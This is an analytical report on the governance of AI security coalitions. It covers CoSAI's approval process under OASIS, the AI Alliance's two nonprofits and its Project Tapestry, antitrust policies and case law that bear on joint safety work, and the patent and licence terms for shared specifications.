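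The five-day review does not obviously fit OASIS's timetable. The Open Project Rules require a PGB to notify all contributors at least 14 days before it begins a vote or consensus call on a release. Neither those rules nor the *Committee Operations Process* mentions a five-day review or allows a project to shorten the notice period.

The two periods may overlap. CoSAI could send the 14-day notice when the workstream finished its draft, then hold the review and the TSC's vote during those 14 days. If CoSAI instead treated five days as sufficient notice, OASIS's longer period should prevail. OASIS does not let committees adopt standing rules that conflict with policies its directors have approved, and its staff may rescind any that do.

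CoSAI may also publish some papers without putting them through OASIS's formal release process. *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary*, in Journal of Cyber Policy, says the TSC "released" a set of security principles for agents, although the TSC has no power to approve an official release. This may just be loose wording in publicity, and the PGB may have approved the principles beforehand. If the TSC did publish them on its own authority, they have less official standing than most readers would assume.

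A 14-day wait would be a problem for urgent advice, such as a warning about an attack already under way. CoSAI's contributors could still put a draft in the public repository immediately, and companies could start using it. But CoSAI would not yet have endorsed the draft, which might make a cautious security team hesitate.

### From a release to an international standard

Most guidance can stop at the release stage. A specification is more useful when many companies need to build something the same way, such as a common format for recording where a model came from. OASIS has a longer approval process for specifications.

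| Stage | Decision by the PGB | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Consensus or a vote | 14 days' notice |
| Project Specification Draft | Consensus or a vote | 14 days' notice; at least two sponsors on the board |
| Project Specification | Special Majority Vote | Another 14 days' notice; a check by OASIS staff |
| OASIS Standard | Special Majority Vote to nominate it | Three Statements of Use; public review; a call for consent |
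| Submission to an outside body | Special Majority Vote | Approval as an OASIS Standard |

Any code in a Project Specification must become a release before it enters this process, but a written guide does not have to. The electronic ballot on a Project Specification must stay open for at least seven days. Together with two 14-day notice periods, this means a draft would need at least five weeks to become a Project Specification, even if nobody objected.

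The board may not name one company's product as the exclusive or privileged implementation of a specification. This safeguard is useful because the coalition's sponsors sell competing security products. Google, for example, could contribute code that implements a CoSAI specification, but the board could not declare it the official version that everyone else had to use.

The board needs three Statements of Use before it can nominate a specification as an OASIS Standard. In each one, an organisation or person confirms that they have successfully used or implemented it. Three is a low number for a widely used technology, but the requirement stops a committee from standardising something nobody has tried. The proposal then goes to public review and a call for consent, which brings in OASIS members from outside the project.

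OASIS can submit an OASIS Standard to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or a similar body. ISO's approval can help a standard reach governments and companies unfamiliar with CoSAI. According to OASIS's request form, the project behind a standard can always ask OASIS to submit it. If that project has closed and no other committee maintains the standard, any five OASIS member organisations can ask instead, so a CoSAI standard could reach ISO even after CoSAI had ended.

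### What OASIS controls

OASIS staff select the tools CoSAI uses, run the Special Majority ballots and check that a proposed specification meets the formal requirements before voting starts. They have little say over CoSAI's technical advice, and do not choose its topics or decide whether its recommendations are sound.

OASIS can also step in when a project stops functioning. A PGB without a chair must suspend all work except choosing a new chair, and after 180 days the Administrator may close the PGB. The repositories stay open after that, and either the remaining maintainers or the Administrator can appoint new maintainers. OASIS's directors can also remove a committee's chair at any time.

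Contributors have limited rights of appeal. A contributor or PGB member can appeal to the Administrator if the chairs arrange a meeting or decision in a way that excludes them. People can challenge the Administrator's own actions through OASIS's appeals process for technical committees. OASIS's *Technical Committee (TC) Process* (2017), an older edition of the committee rules, involves the board of directors in appeals, so the directors probably have the final say. The Open Project Rules offer no separate appeal to a contributor who took part in the process but thinks the PGB was wrong to reject a paper.

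The directors can also change the Open Project Rules, and the changes apply to existing projects as soon as OASIS adopts them. The directors approved the 2022 version on 14 June with immediate effect, and OASIS announced it to members on 1 July. LF Projects usually gives its projects 30 days before a new policy takes effect.

In principle, OASIS could use this power to let projects widen their scopes, although companies that had joined because of the old limit would have good reason to complain. OASIS cannot change a CLA that someone has already signed. If it needed different terms, it would have to ask the signer to sign a new agreement.

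## The AI Alliance and its own two nonprofits

The AI Alliance has no host, so it had to set up its own legal entities, write its own project rules and find its own administrative staff. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023, and it incorporated 18 months later. The two founders then had more formal power over it than any one company has in the Agentic AI Foundation, but by late November 2026 neither had a named representative on its boards.

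### From launch to incorporation

The alliance's members agreed on broad aims first and planned to form technical working groups and design a governance structure later. Darío Gil of IBM complained to Weiss that discussion of AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". He would not name them, but the alliance favoured models that anyone can download, while OpenAI and Google kept theirs private.

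IBM was willing to join groups that had a host. It helps lead CoSAI's technical committee, and LF AI & Data Foundation's *Governing Board* lists an IBM engineer, Brad Topol, among the directors of that Linux Foundation body. One possible reason the alliance went without a host is that it wanted both to raise charitable money for research and to lobby governments, which American tax law makes hard to do inside one organisation.

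On 20 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two nonprofits, a charity under section 501(c)(3) and a trade association under section 501(c)(6). It had already grown to more than 180 member organisations without a legal entity. It said the new entities would let it run more projects and "undertake significant fundraising".

### What each nonprofit may do

The charity coordinates research, publishes AI software, data and models, and educates people about AI. The trade association lobbies and works on commercial standards. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, and an unnamed representative of Meta became founding co-chairs of both boards.

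The charity's other four directors came from the data company BrightQuery, the web archive Common Crawl, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the university ETH Zurich. The association had only two other directors, from the AI company Aitomatic and the software company ServiceNow. IBM and Meta therefore held a third of the seats on the charity's board and half of those on the association's. By comparison, Anthropic gave the Agentic AI Foundation its best-known project and holds one of its nine board seats.

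Unlike the charity, the association can make lobbying its main activity. In summer 2026, the AI Alliance described the association as "unconstrained by nonprofit lobbying limits" and said it was seeking $2.5 million for that year's policy campaign. It planned to spend members' dues on a publicity campaign, briefings for Congress and federal agencies, and a proposed policy framework for AI.

The association warns companies that regulation "could significantly block open source AI models". That fear may be reasonable, but it gives the association a stake in whether governments decide that some models are too dangerous to release openly. Although the charity is a separate legal entity and may reach its own view, the two share finance and marketing staff and fundraising targets, so readers of the charity's research on open models should know what the association is lobbying for.

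The charity's tax status was also unsettled. The 2025 announcement called it a "registered 501(c)(3)", but a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page at the end of November 2026 said that its application for recognition was still pending with the Internal Revenue Service. Donors could not yet be sure of a tax deduction, which was awkward for the alliance's new Open Source AI Fund, as it aimed to raise $25 million from philanthropists by the end of the year.

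### What the steering committee cannot decide

According to the AI Alliance's governance summary, the two boards handle finance, legal matters and contracts, and set project requirements. They generally stay out of day-to-day technical decisions. An Operations Committee brings in new projects and supports existing ones.

The Program Steering Committee advises on strategy and monitors progress across all projects. In June 2025 it had representatives from 20 member organisations, including companies, universities, governments and nonprofits. It is not allowed to take part in the daily decisions of individual projects, which project leaders make. It can admit a project for the alliance to run or support only if a board delegates that decision to it.

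If the committee thought a project's new tool for testing models would mostly help attackers, it could advise the project's leaders to change the tool or ask the relevant board to drop the project. It probably could not order the leaders to withdraw the release. CoSAI's governing board has more control because it must approve anything CoSAI officially publishes.

In January 2026, the AI Alliance listed a seat on the committee among the benefits of its trade association's $75,000 "Anchor" membership, which was by invitation only. Since the committee oversees projects in both nonprofits, this membership also gave a company some influence over the charity's work. By July, the association had new membership tiers, and the top tier offered a seat on a policy committee instead.

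### Three kinds of project

The alliance sorts its projects by who controls them.

| | Managed project | Supported project | Member project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The alliance, usually through the project's leaders | A member organisation | A member organisation |
| Help from the alliance | Full support | Selected help, such as marketing or testing for weaknesses | None by default |
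| Who approves entry | One of the two boards, or its delegate | One of the two boards, or its delegate | The member and the Operations Committee |

A managed project answers to either the charity or the association, depending on its goals and funding. A company that wants publicity for its software without giving up control would choose one of the other two kinds of project.

All three kinds of project must meet the same basic conditions. A project has to name its leaders, explain how they make decisions and tell outsiders how to contribute. It must also disclose where its code, data and funding came from, and release its results openly under a permissive licence. Its leaders must accept the alliance's code of conduct and competition rules. Disclosing funding is particularly useful for safety work because it lets readers see when a company has paid for a test of its own model.

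The alliance has little power to enforce these conditions on a supported project. It can end its support, and it reserves the right to "rally the community" to find a remedy. A company that controls the code could ignore both, although other developers could keep using any code the company had released under an open licence.

### Borrowed rules and the safe-use exception

Open-source developers would recognise much of the alliance's rulebook. Contributors to managed projects keep ownership of their work and use a Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement confirming their right to submit it under the project's licence. The alliance has a standard open licence for each type of material, including code, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Like the hosts, it has competition guidelines, and project leaders are supposed to read out or show a reminder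 of them at formal meetings. It bans confidential information from all its projects and events, so it could not run the incident exchange that Nvidia's alliance has proposed.

The rules on model licences are less familiar. Either board, or its delegate, can let a managed project depart from the standard licences. The alliance gives a concern about safe use as one possible reason. Supported projects that build large general-purpose models have more freedom and can use a licence that forbids certain uses, if the Operations Committee accepts its terms when the project joins.

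The AI Alliance has a procedure for approving a licence that forbids using the work for cyberattacks, whereas MCP's rules allow the project's leaders to approve only another open licence, which could not include that ban.

However, a licence is unlikely to deter someone who downloads a model to break into a hospital's computers. Developers who discovered that their finished model gave useful help with a biological weapon would need to keep the weights private, and the exception does not clearly allow this. It covers the choice of licence, while a separate condition requires projects to make their results openly available. The rules let a project hold back unfinished work, but they encourage it to "release early and often". To let developers withhold a finished model, the board would probably have to change the rules or make a special decision.

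### Comparison with a hosted coalition

A host is almost certainly cheaper for a small coalition. At the rates Linux Foundation Europe charges the project it calls OWF, a group with €200,000 in annual receipts would pay €18,000 for administration, much less than an accountant would cost. With €10 million in receipts, the fee would be €630,000, and the group could reasonably consider employing its own staff. The alliance has a seven-person programme team, including a finance and operations lead who does much of the work such a fee would cover.

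A hosted group also saves time at the start because it does not have to create its own nonprofits. Once the AI Alliance had created its two, however, it could change its rules without asking a host. If its boards wanted to take up a new risk, they would not face the limit that stops CoSAI from widening its scope.

The same freedom removes an outside check. LF Projects must approve changes to a project's charter, and OASIS staff run CoSAI's most important ballots. The AI Alliance's boards, by contrast, set the requirements for projects and decide on exceptions to the licence rules. Tax authorities and courts can intervene if the nonprofits break the law, but they are unlikely to intervene over a weak safety test that a board approved. A host would make it harder for a founder to change the procedure that produced the test, though it would not judge the test either.

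### The founders' retreat from the boards

In August 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed Annunziata as chairman of the charity and as the only director of the trade association. It listed no one from Meta on either board. By 29 November, the alliance had also removed Annunziata from the page, which then listed five directors and no chair for the charity, and no directors for the association. In 2025, the alliance had expected both boards to grow.

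The reasons are unclear. Annunziata may have changed jobs, and the website may be missing the association's new directors. But companies deciding whether to pay dues to a lobbying group would reasonably want to know who runs it.

Meta was still on the association's list of member organisations in July 2026, though this is weak evidence of how much it was contributing. It had become a Premier Sponsor of CoSAI five months earlier. IBM remained more visibly involved, so the alliance has not yet had to manage without it. The alliance's lead for Europe works at IBM Research, IBM hosted an alliance event in New York in October, and in November it published a design for AI infrastructure in India with two Indian organisations.

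Founders can also lose interest in a hosted coalition. The host would still hold the coalition's name and money and could keep its accounts going while the remaining members looked for new leaders. The AI Alliance has to find new leaders itself, and its charity seems better able to do so than its trade association.

### Project Tapestry

The alliance's most ambitious later project is Project Tapestry, which it launched on 8 April 2026 (AI Alliance, 2026). Its chief science advisor is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs. The project aims to let organisations in different countries train a shared model without giving one another their sensitive data. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the updated weights. The project combines these into an improved shared model, which each partner can adapt and own.

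According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, the first trial ended on 1 September and involved sites in India, Australia and the United States. Training continued when a site lost its connection, but the sites had to combine their weights often. Combining them half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. Unequal hardware also caused trouble, because the Indian site finished its data early and received only a couple of updates from the Australian one.

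The partners also trained models on culturally specific material. This changed how the models answered surveys about values but had no significant effect on their behaviour in open-ended use. The AI Alliance deserves credit for publishing this result. It matters beyond Tapestry because a safety test that relied on a model's answers about its values could misjudge how the model behaves.

The consortium's named members include India's BharatGen, Monash University in Australia and Aitomatic, but not IBM or Meta, so the alliance can evidently start new technical work without either founder as a named partner. But control may just be moving to a different small group. The charity's directors include the chief executive of Aitomatic and the technology chief of Common Crawl, which is joining the consortium for the next stage.

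Tapestry's governance is unfinished, much as the alliance's was in 2023. Its code is in the alliance's shared repository, as a managed project's would be, and the trade association lists the consortium as one of its three areas of work. But the roadmap includes "initial governance & entity" in the stage that began in September 2026, so Tapestry may get its own legal entity.

The choice of structure will matter much more if the project succeeds in its goal of building a model that performs better than any other. It may attempt training at that scale from summer 2027. Under the roadmap, progress depends on technical results, partners' commitments, computing power, data and funding, but not on any safety condition. The alliance says there is "no single authority over the run". If one site found that the shared model could carry out serious cyberattacks, partners in several countries might already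 have copies of the weights. The partners would need to have agreed beforehand who could halt the training and whether the others had to stop using the model.

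## The antitrust policies and the protection they give

Most AI security coalitions work under antitrust policies that long predate them. The Linux Foundation's board last amended its policy in October 2007, and OASIS's board approved its own in February 2008. Both consist mainly of rules on what competitors may discuss and what to do when a discussion goes wrong. Neither gives a company immunity. Two American statutes offer some protection, but the one written for standards bodies does not cover the companies that take part in them.

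### Five sets of rules

The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy* uses dated wording and applies to "Linux user advisory councils" and to standards for "Linux-based products". LF Projects' *Antitrust Policy* (2017) covers MCP and the other series of LF Projects, LLC. It keeps most of the older wording but drops most of the references to Linux.

Linux Foundation Europe's *Antitrust Policy* repeats nearly the same text. Its new opening paragraph borrows from two of the four conditions for exemption under Article 101(3), claiming technical progress and a fair share of the benefit for everyone, but does not address the other two.

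Under the 2007 text, a member who objects to a discussion must "either" have the protest noted in the minutes or report it to the foundation's lawyer. Both later versions omit the second option but keep the word "either", which is left over from the copying.

OASIS's directors changed the title of their antitrust document from "Policy" to "Guidelines" when they adopted it, according to the board minutes (OASIS, 2008). The guidelines still bind CoSAI's sponsors by contract, because OASIS's *Policies & Guidelines* lists them among the terms of the membership agreement for Open Projects.

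The AI Alliance's governance summary covers its competition rules only briefly.

| Rules | Date | Topics off limits | Duties at meetings | Who acts on a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Amended October 2007 | Ten categories, including prices, capacity and product plans | Keep to an agenda, take minutes, protest, leave | Participants and the foundation's lawyers |
| LF Projects | September 2017 | The same ten | The same | Participants |
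| Linux Foundation Europe | None given | The same ten, plus changes in sources of supply | The same | Participants |
| OASIS | February 2008 | Prices, distribution, division of markets, customers or suppliers, and anything else improper | Staff stop the discussion and document it | Staff |
| AI Alliance | None given | Anything that helps competitors restrain competition; confidential information | Leaders give a reminder | No one named in the summary |

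### What competitors may not discuss

Members of the Linux Foundation may not exchange certain information "in fact or appearance", including prices, costs, profits, production capacity, bids, market shares and business strategy. They also may not discuss particular suppliers or customers in ways that might lead companies to exclude or pressure them.

Exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody promises anything. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. They had not agreed to charge the same amount, but the Supreme Court still found a violation of the Sherman Act because the exchange tended to stabilise prices.

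For AI companies, the most awkward item on the list is any individual company's plans for the "design, characteristics, production, distribution, marketing or introduction dates" of a product. If a developer told its competitors that its next model would not be ready until summer, the competitors could safely delay their own. But security engineers often have good reasons to discuss future products, such as to explain how the next version will fix a flaw. The policy has no exception for such discussions, so a cautious engineer would ask a lawyer first.

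The list in the staff summary of OASIS's *Antitrust Guidelines* is shorter and does not mention product plans. It ends with any other topic that would be "inappropriate for competitors to discuss", which probably includes release dates, but engineers have to infer that. The rules also apply at social events and in informal conversations between members, which is sensible because competitors who want to fix prices are unlikely to discuss it in a formal meeting.

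### Duties in the room

Under the Linux Foundation's three policies, participants must keep to a prepared agenda and insist on accurate minutes. They must object to any discussion that appears to break the rules, leave if it continues, and have their objection recorded.

Leaving quietly may not be enough to protect a company. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, including attendance at a meeting followed by similar behaviour. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that a company can show it withdrew from a conspiracy by acting inconsistently with the conspiracy's aims and making those actions known to the others. European courts are stricter and generally presume that a company which attended an anticompetitive meeting took part in the scheme, unless it openly distanced itself. A protest in the minutes is good evidence under either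 system.

The Linux Foundation depends heavily on participants to police one another. Its policies set no penalty for breaking the rules, and participants only have to use their "best reasonable efforts" to comply. Engineers may be reluctant to accuse a colleague from a company that pays for their project.

OASIS expects its staff to intervene immediately when a discussion raises antitrust concerns and to document what happened. Staff have less reason than members do to worry about offending a competitor, and OASIS warns them that they could be criminally prosecuted for a violation. However, they can only interrupt conversations they hear.

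### Hydrolevel and the misuse of a host's name

The Linux Foundation's 2007 policy warns that the Supreme Court has held trade associations responsible for "unauthorized, as well as authorized" acts of their members. The policy does not name the case, but the description fits *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982).

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler safety code that most American states had made law. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until Hydrolevel, a smaller company, introduced one with a time delay and won over an important customer.

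A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chair, and together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would comply. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the chair, who had helped write it, and he drafted the reply. The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead, suggested that such a device would be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used it against Hydrolevel.

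ASME argued that it had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway, by six votes to three, because ASME had put these men in a position where outsiders would reasonably believe they spoke for it. The Court also thought that liability would encourage ASME to prevent future abuse.

A modern host could easily face a similar problem. Suppose a customer asks a coalition whether a start-up's AI agent follows its security guidance, and the volunteer who answers works for a competing company. Because the answer would carry the host's name, it would hurt the start-up more than anything the competitor could say on its own. To avoid this, the host could require a second reviewer with no stake in the market and keep volunteers from issuing informal rulings in its name.

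The 2007 policy contains two clauses that help. Participants must understand the "purposes and authority" of each committee, and the foundation's policy is to discuss proposed programmes thoroughly with lawyers before starting them. LF Projects and Linux Foundation Europe left both clauses out of their policies, along with the warning about liability, though their staff may well follow the same practices. OASIS has a separate policy on how to request an interpretation of one of its standards, the process that went wrong at ASME.

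### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes that protect electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association's electrical code approved steel pipe, and Indian Head wanted it to approve plastic pipe as well. An expert panel supported the change, which then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting in 1980.

Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe for wiring, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees who did not work on electrical products. Organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. The association's directors found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them.

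Allied argued that influencing the code was lobbying, because many governments copied the code into law. Companies may lobby a government even when their aim is to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two, since a private association whose members have money at stake is not a legislature. A jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples, for sales it lost because of the code's influence on buyers.

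The case matters for hosts because Allied lost even though it had technically followed the association's rules. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition, but it expected associations to base them on expert judgement and to have procedures that stop members with a stake in the result from biasing it.

The 2007 policy has such procedures. The foundation must publish proposed standards on its website and consider comments from anyone they affect, including non-members. Its working groups must choose standards for their quality and technical merit. The two later policies omit these duties too. A project can compensate in its own rules, as MCP does by inviting public comments on proposals, but a company joining an LF Projects series should check that its project has done so.

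OASIS makes it harder to pack CoSAI's board, since each sponsor has only one vote. To do so, a company would have to persuade other companies to become sponsors, which would take much more effort than bringing its own employees to a meeting.

### What a court asks when a standard harms a competitor

According to *Cooperative Standard Setting*, plaintiffs in lawsuits over standards usually argue that a standard helped competitors coordinate (collusion), that it unfairly shut a company out (exclusion), or both. Most cases rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

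Suppose a coalition published a specification for recording where an AI model came from that was incompatible with a small company's product. To win an antitrust case, the company would have to show that there was an agreement, which would be easy if the coalition had voted on the specification. It would also have to show harm to competition in a market, not just that it had lost sales to a better design.

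The court would then look at how the coalition chose the specification. Published reasons, outside comments and technical tests would help the defendants. Emails in which two large members discussed how to keep the small company out would badly hurt the defense.

The court would also examine what members did afterwards. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that the American Gas Association had unfairly refused to approve its product, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. The alleged refusal to supply gas was more harmful than the lack of approval because the heater could not work without gas.

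Standards must stay voluntary. Under all three Linux Foundation policies, members may not agree to reject competing standards or try to stop a company from selling a product that does not comply with a standard. OASIS members remain free to design and market their own products. The AI Alliance's reminder includes a similar assurance that taking part does not commit anyone to a particular technology. A coalition could therefore publish a safety test for new models, but its members could not use these rules to make one another pass it before a release.

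Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding competitively on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. Defendants cannot justify a standard just by arguing that the public is better off with less competition, but they can still argue that it improves competition, for example by helping customers identify secure products.

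An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety benefits against lost competition. The objection mainly concerns agreements to slow AI development. It is much weaker against a technical standard that leaves every company free to release what it likes.

### The statutes that reduce the risk

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to encourage joint research. It extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004, through the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act.

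The law provides two main benefits. First, a court must judge the covered activity under the rule of reason, whether or not the group has notified the government. Second, if the group has filed a notice, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. On a $10 million loss, the defendants would owe $10 million in damages instead of the usual $30 million.

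A joint venture must file a notice within 90 days of signing its written agreement, and a standards body within 90 days of starting the activity. Both file with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law. A joint venture names its members and describes its aims in the notice. A standards body gives its name and main place of business, with documents showing the nature and scope of its work.

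The government publishes these notices in the *Federal Register*, its official journal. A company considering a coalition can check there whether the coalition or its host has filed, and whether the notice covers the planned work. It should also check the date, because a joint venture has to report changes in its membership. The Open Secure AI Alliance grew so fast after its launch that any notice filed then would have been out of date within days.

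The 2004 act protects a standards body but not the companies taking part in it. If OASIS had filed a notice and a competitor won a lawsuit over a CoSAI standard, OASIS would owe only actual damages, while a sponsor found liable could still owe triple that amount. The act would have helped ASME without rewarding McDonnell & Miller. That is fair enough, but a host's filing should give members little reassurance.

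To be covered by the law, the host must also develop voluntary consensus standards openly, with due process, an appeals procedure and a balance of interests. OASIS has many of these features. A plaintiff might argue that CoSAI lacks balance, because its board consists of paying sponsors and one representative of the technical committee. Much of CoSAI's output is guides and tools, which may not count as standards.

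A coalition might do better to file as a joint research venture, because the protection then extends to its members. The definition of such a venture covers testing and the exchange of research information, so joint work on defences against prompt injection could fit. It excludes exchanges of price or marketing information that is not reasonably needed for the research. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture.

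The second exclusion is a serious problem for developers that want to slow down together, because each would be promising to limit its own separate research. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says the law only partly protects such agreements and recommends involving the government. The text of the exclusion supports this view, though Holland & Knight is a law firm whose clients might need that advice.

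### American guidance since 2024

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult joint guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 without replacing them. They said this was partly because the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions or deal with technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing.

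The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the withdrawal a "costly error". Its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance* (2026) highlighted the loss of two "safety zones". One covered most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of any affected market. The other covered joint research if at least three independent competitors were able and motivated to do similar work.

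The loss probably matters less to AI coalitions than this criticism suggests. A group that includes Google and Microsoft would hold more than 20% of many markets, and a group that included most frontier developers might leave fewer than three comparable competitors outside it. The guidelines also excluded standard setting, as ITIF itself points out, so they never covered an important part of what OASIS does.

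An earlier safe harbour for exchanging data would not have helped much either. The agencies wrote it for health care, but companies in other industries used it as a guide until the Biden administration withdrew it. It required that a third party collect the data, that each statistic have at least five contributors, and that the information be more than three months old, which is too old to be of much use during a cyberattack.

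The most relevant guidance for security work is a 2014 policy statement in which both agencies said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement focused on technical details, such as the signatures of known attacks and the measures that stop them. It would therefore give some reassurance to companies sharing details of a new prompt injection attack, but much less to companies discussing when to release a model.

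Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange threat indicators and defensive measures. The act's original expiry date was in September 2025, so a coalition should check whether the exemption is in force before relying on it.

In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new collaboration guidelines should cover, including information sharing and other uses of new technology. Comments were due by 24 April. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, who had dissented when the earlier guidelines were withdrawn, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

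In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow the most advanced work and proposed a limited antitrust exemption for safety cooperation. Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging", meaning they would protect the companies from new competitors. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

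Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming. He said the department was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to address AI. He also offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked so far (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

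A narrower bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report, citing one unnamed person, that the text had gone into the annual defence bill. The bill would be much more useful for comparing incidents than for agreeing on release dates.

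In mid-November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance. Most of those on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel opposed an exemption, and several suggested that companies request a business review letter. To get one, a group describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Electric Power Research Institute obtained such a letter in 2000 for a plan under which energy companies would exchange information about physical and cyber security, but not about prices or future business plans.

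A coalition with a specific plan would gain more from a letter like this than from waiting for general guidelines. Neither a letter nor guidelines would stop a private company from suing, but a judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive.

On 3 December, the Justice Department issued a nine-page memo on AI. In *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, Smalley (2026) describes it as apparently meant to remind companies of their obligations under existing law when they use AI. How a company controls its own AI is a separate question from what agreements it may make with its competitors.

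### What a policy can and cannot do

Engineers who hear the antitrust policy at every meeting are more likely to notice when a conversation about a security flaw turns to a competitor's prices. The policy also gives them a polite reason to interrupt.

There is little public evidence on how often this happens. One example comes from an OASIS mailing list in June 2008, four months after the board approved the guidelines. During a discussion about a proposed committee, some participants brought up a company's competitive position and suggested acting on it. Another participant, Rob (2008), objected, "We can't even discuss that," and linked to the policy. A single email is almost no evidence of general compliance, but it does show a participant using the rules without waiting for staff.

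The policies cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. All three versions of the Linux Foundation's policy state that antitrust law prevails if it conflicts with the policy. They also call the policy "conservative", so a participant can break it without breaking the law, as a company might by accidentally mentioning a release date.

Meeting minutes would help a defendant if they showed that members discussed only a software flaw. But if they showed competitors agreeing to delay a product, they would help the plaintiff, and the antitrust reminder at the top of the page would mostly serve as evidence that everyone had been warned.

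## Licences, patents and contributor agreements

An antitrust policy does little to stop a company from helping to write a shared specification and later demanding patent royalties from everyone who uses it. When many companies follow the same specification, a patent on one required step can affect all their products. They could easily choose another method before building anything, but switching afterwards is expensive, so the patent's owner can then charge much more.

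In the 1990s, Dell helped a trade group, the Video Electronics Standards Association, write a standard for connections inside computers. Dell's representative certified that he knew of no Dell patent that the standard would infringe, but once manufacturers had adopted the standard, Dell claimed they were infringing one. The FTC brought a case, and in a 1996 settlement Dell agreed not to enforce the patent against companies using the standard.

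The manufacturers needed permission to use Dell's patent, which a copyright licence on the standard would not have given them. Hosts therefore try to collect patent promises before anyone builds anything. OASIS has two systems for this, and CoSAI uses the newer one.

### The four modes for Technical Committees

Technical Committees are OASIS's traditional groups for writing standards. Each one chooses an "IPR mode" in its charter (IPR stands for intellectual property rights), which sets the patent terms that participants must offer. OASIS's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) Policy FAQ* defines four modes:

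| Mode | Can the patent's owner charge? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable and Non-Discriminatory (RAND) | Yes, a reasonable fee | Negotiable, above a basic minimum |
| Royalty-Free on RAND Terms | No | Negotiable, above the same minimum |
| Royalty-Free on Limited Terms | No | Only terms that the policy lists |
| Non-Assertion | No | None, because the owner promises not to enforce the patent |

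In the first three modes, a company that wants to use the standard has to ask the patent's owner for a licence. The Non-Assertion mode avoids this step because participants automatically promise not to assert such patents against users of the standard. OASIS (2009) added this mode partly because members suggested it.

Even a committee that writes only advice must choose a patent-licensing mode, because someone may hold a patent on a method it recommends. To change modes later, the committee must close and start again as a new one.

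Under OASIS's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) Policy*, a company's obligations begin 60 days after it joins a committee. They cover the company's essential patents for the whole approved specification, including parts that other companies wrote. A patent claim is essential only if nobody could follow the required parts of the specification without infringing the claim, given the technology available when OASIS approved it.

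### How CoSAI's terms differ

As an Open Project, CoSAI has no IPR mode and instead chooses an open-source licence for each repository from a list in the Open Project Rules. The list includes the Apache, MIT, BSD and Eclipse licences for software and several Creative Commons licences, mostly used for text. Contributors also make a non-assertion covenant, a promise not to enforce certain patents against those who implement a specification.

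The modes apply only to Technical Committees, so CoSAI does not work in the Non-Assertion mode, despite the similar names. OASIS would apply the Open Project terms to a CoSAI specification even if it became an OASIS Standard.

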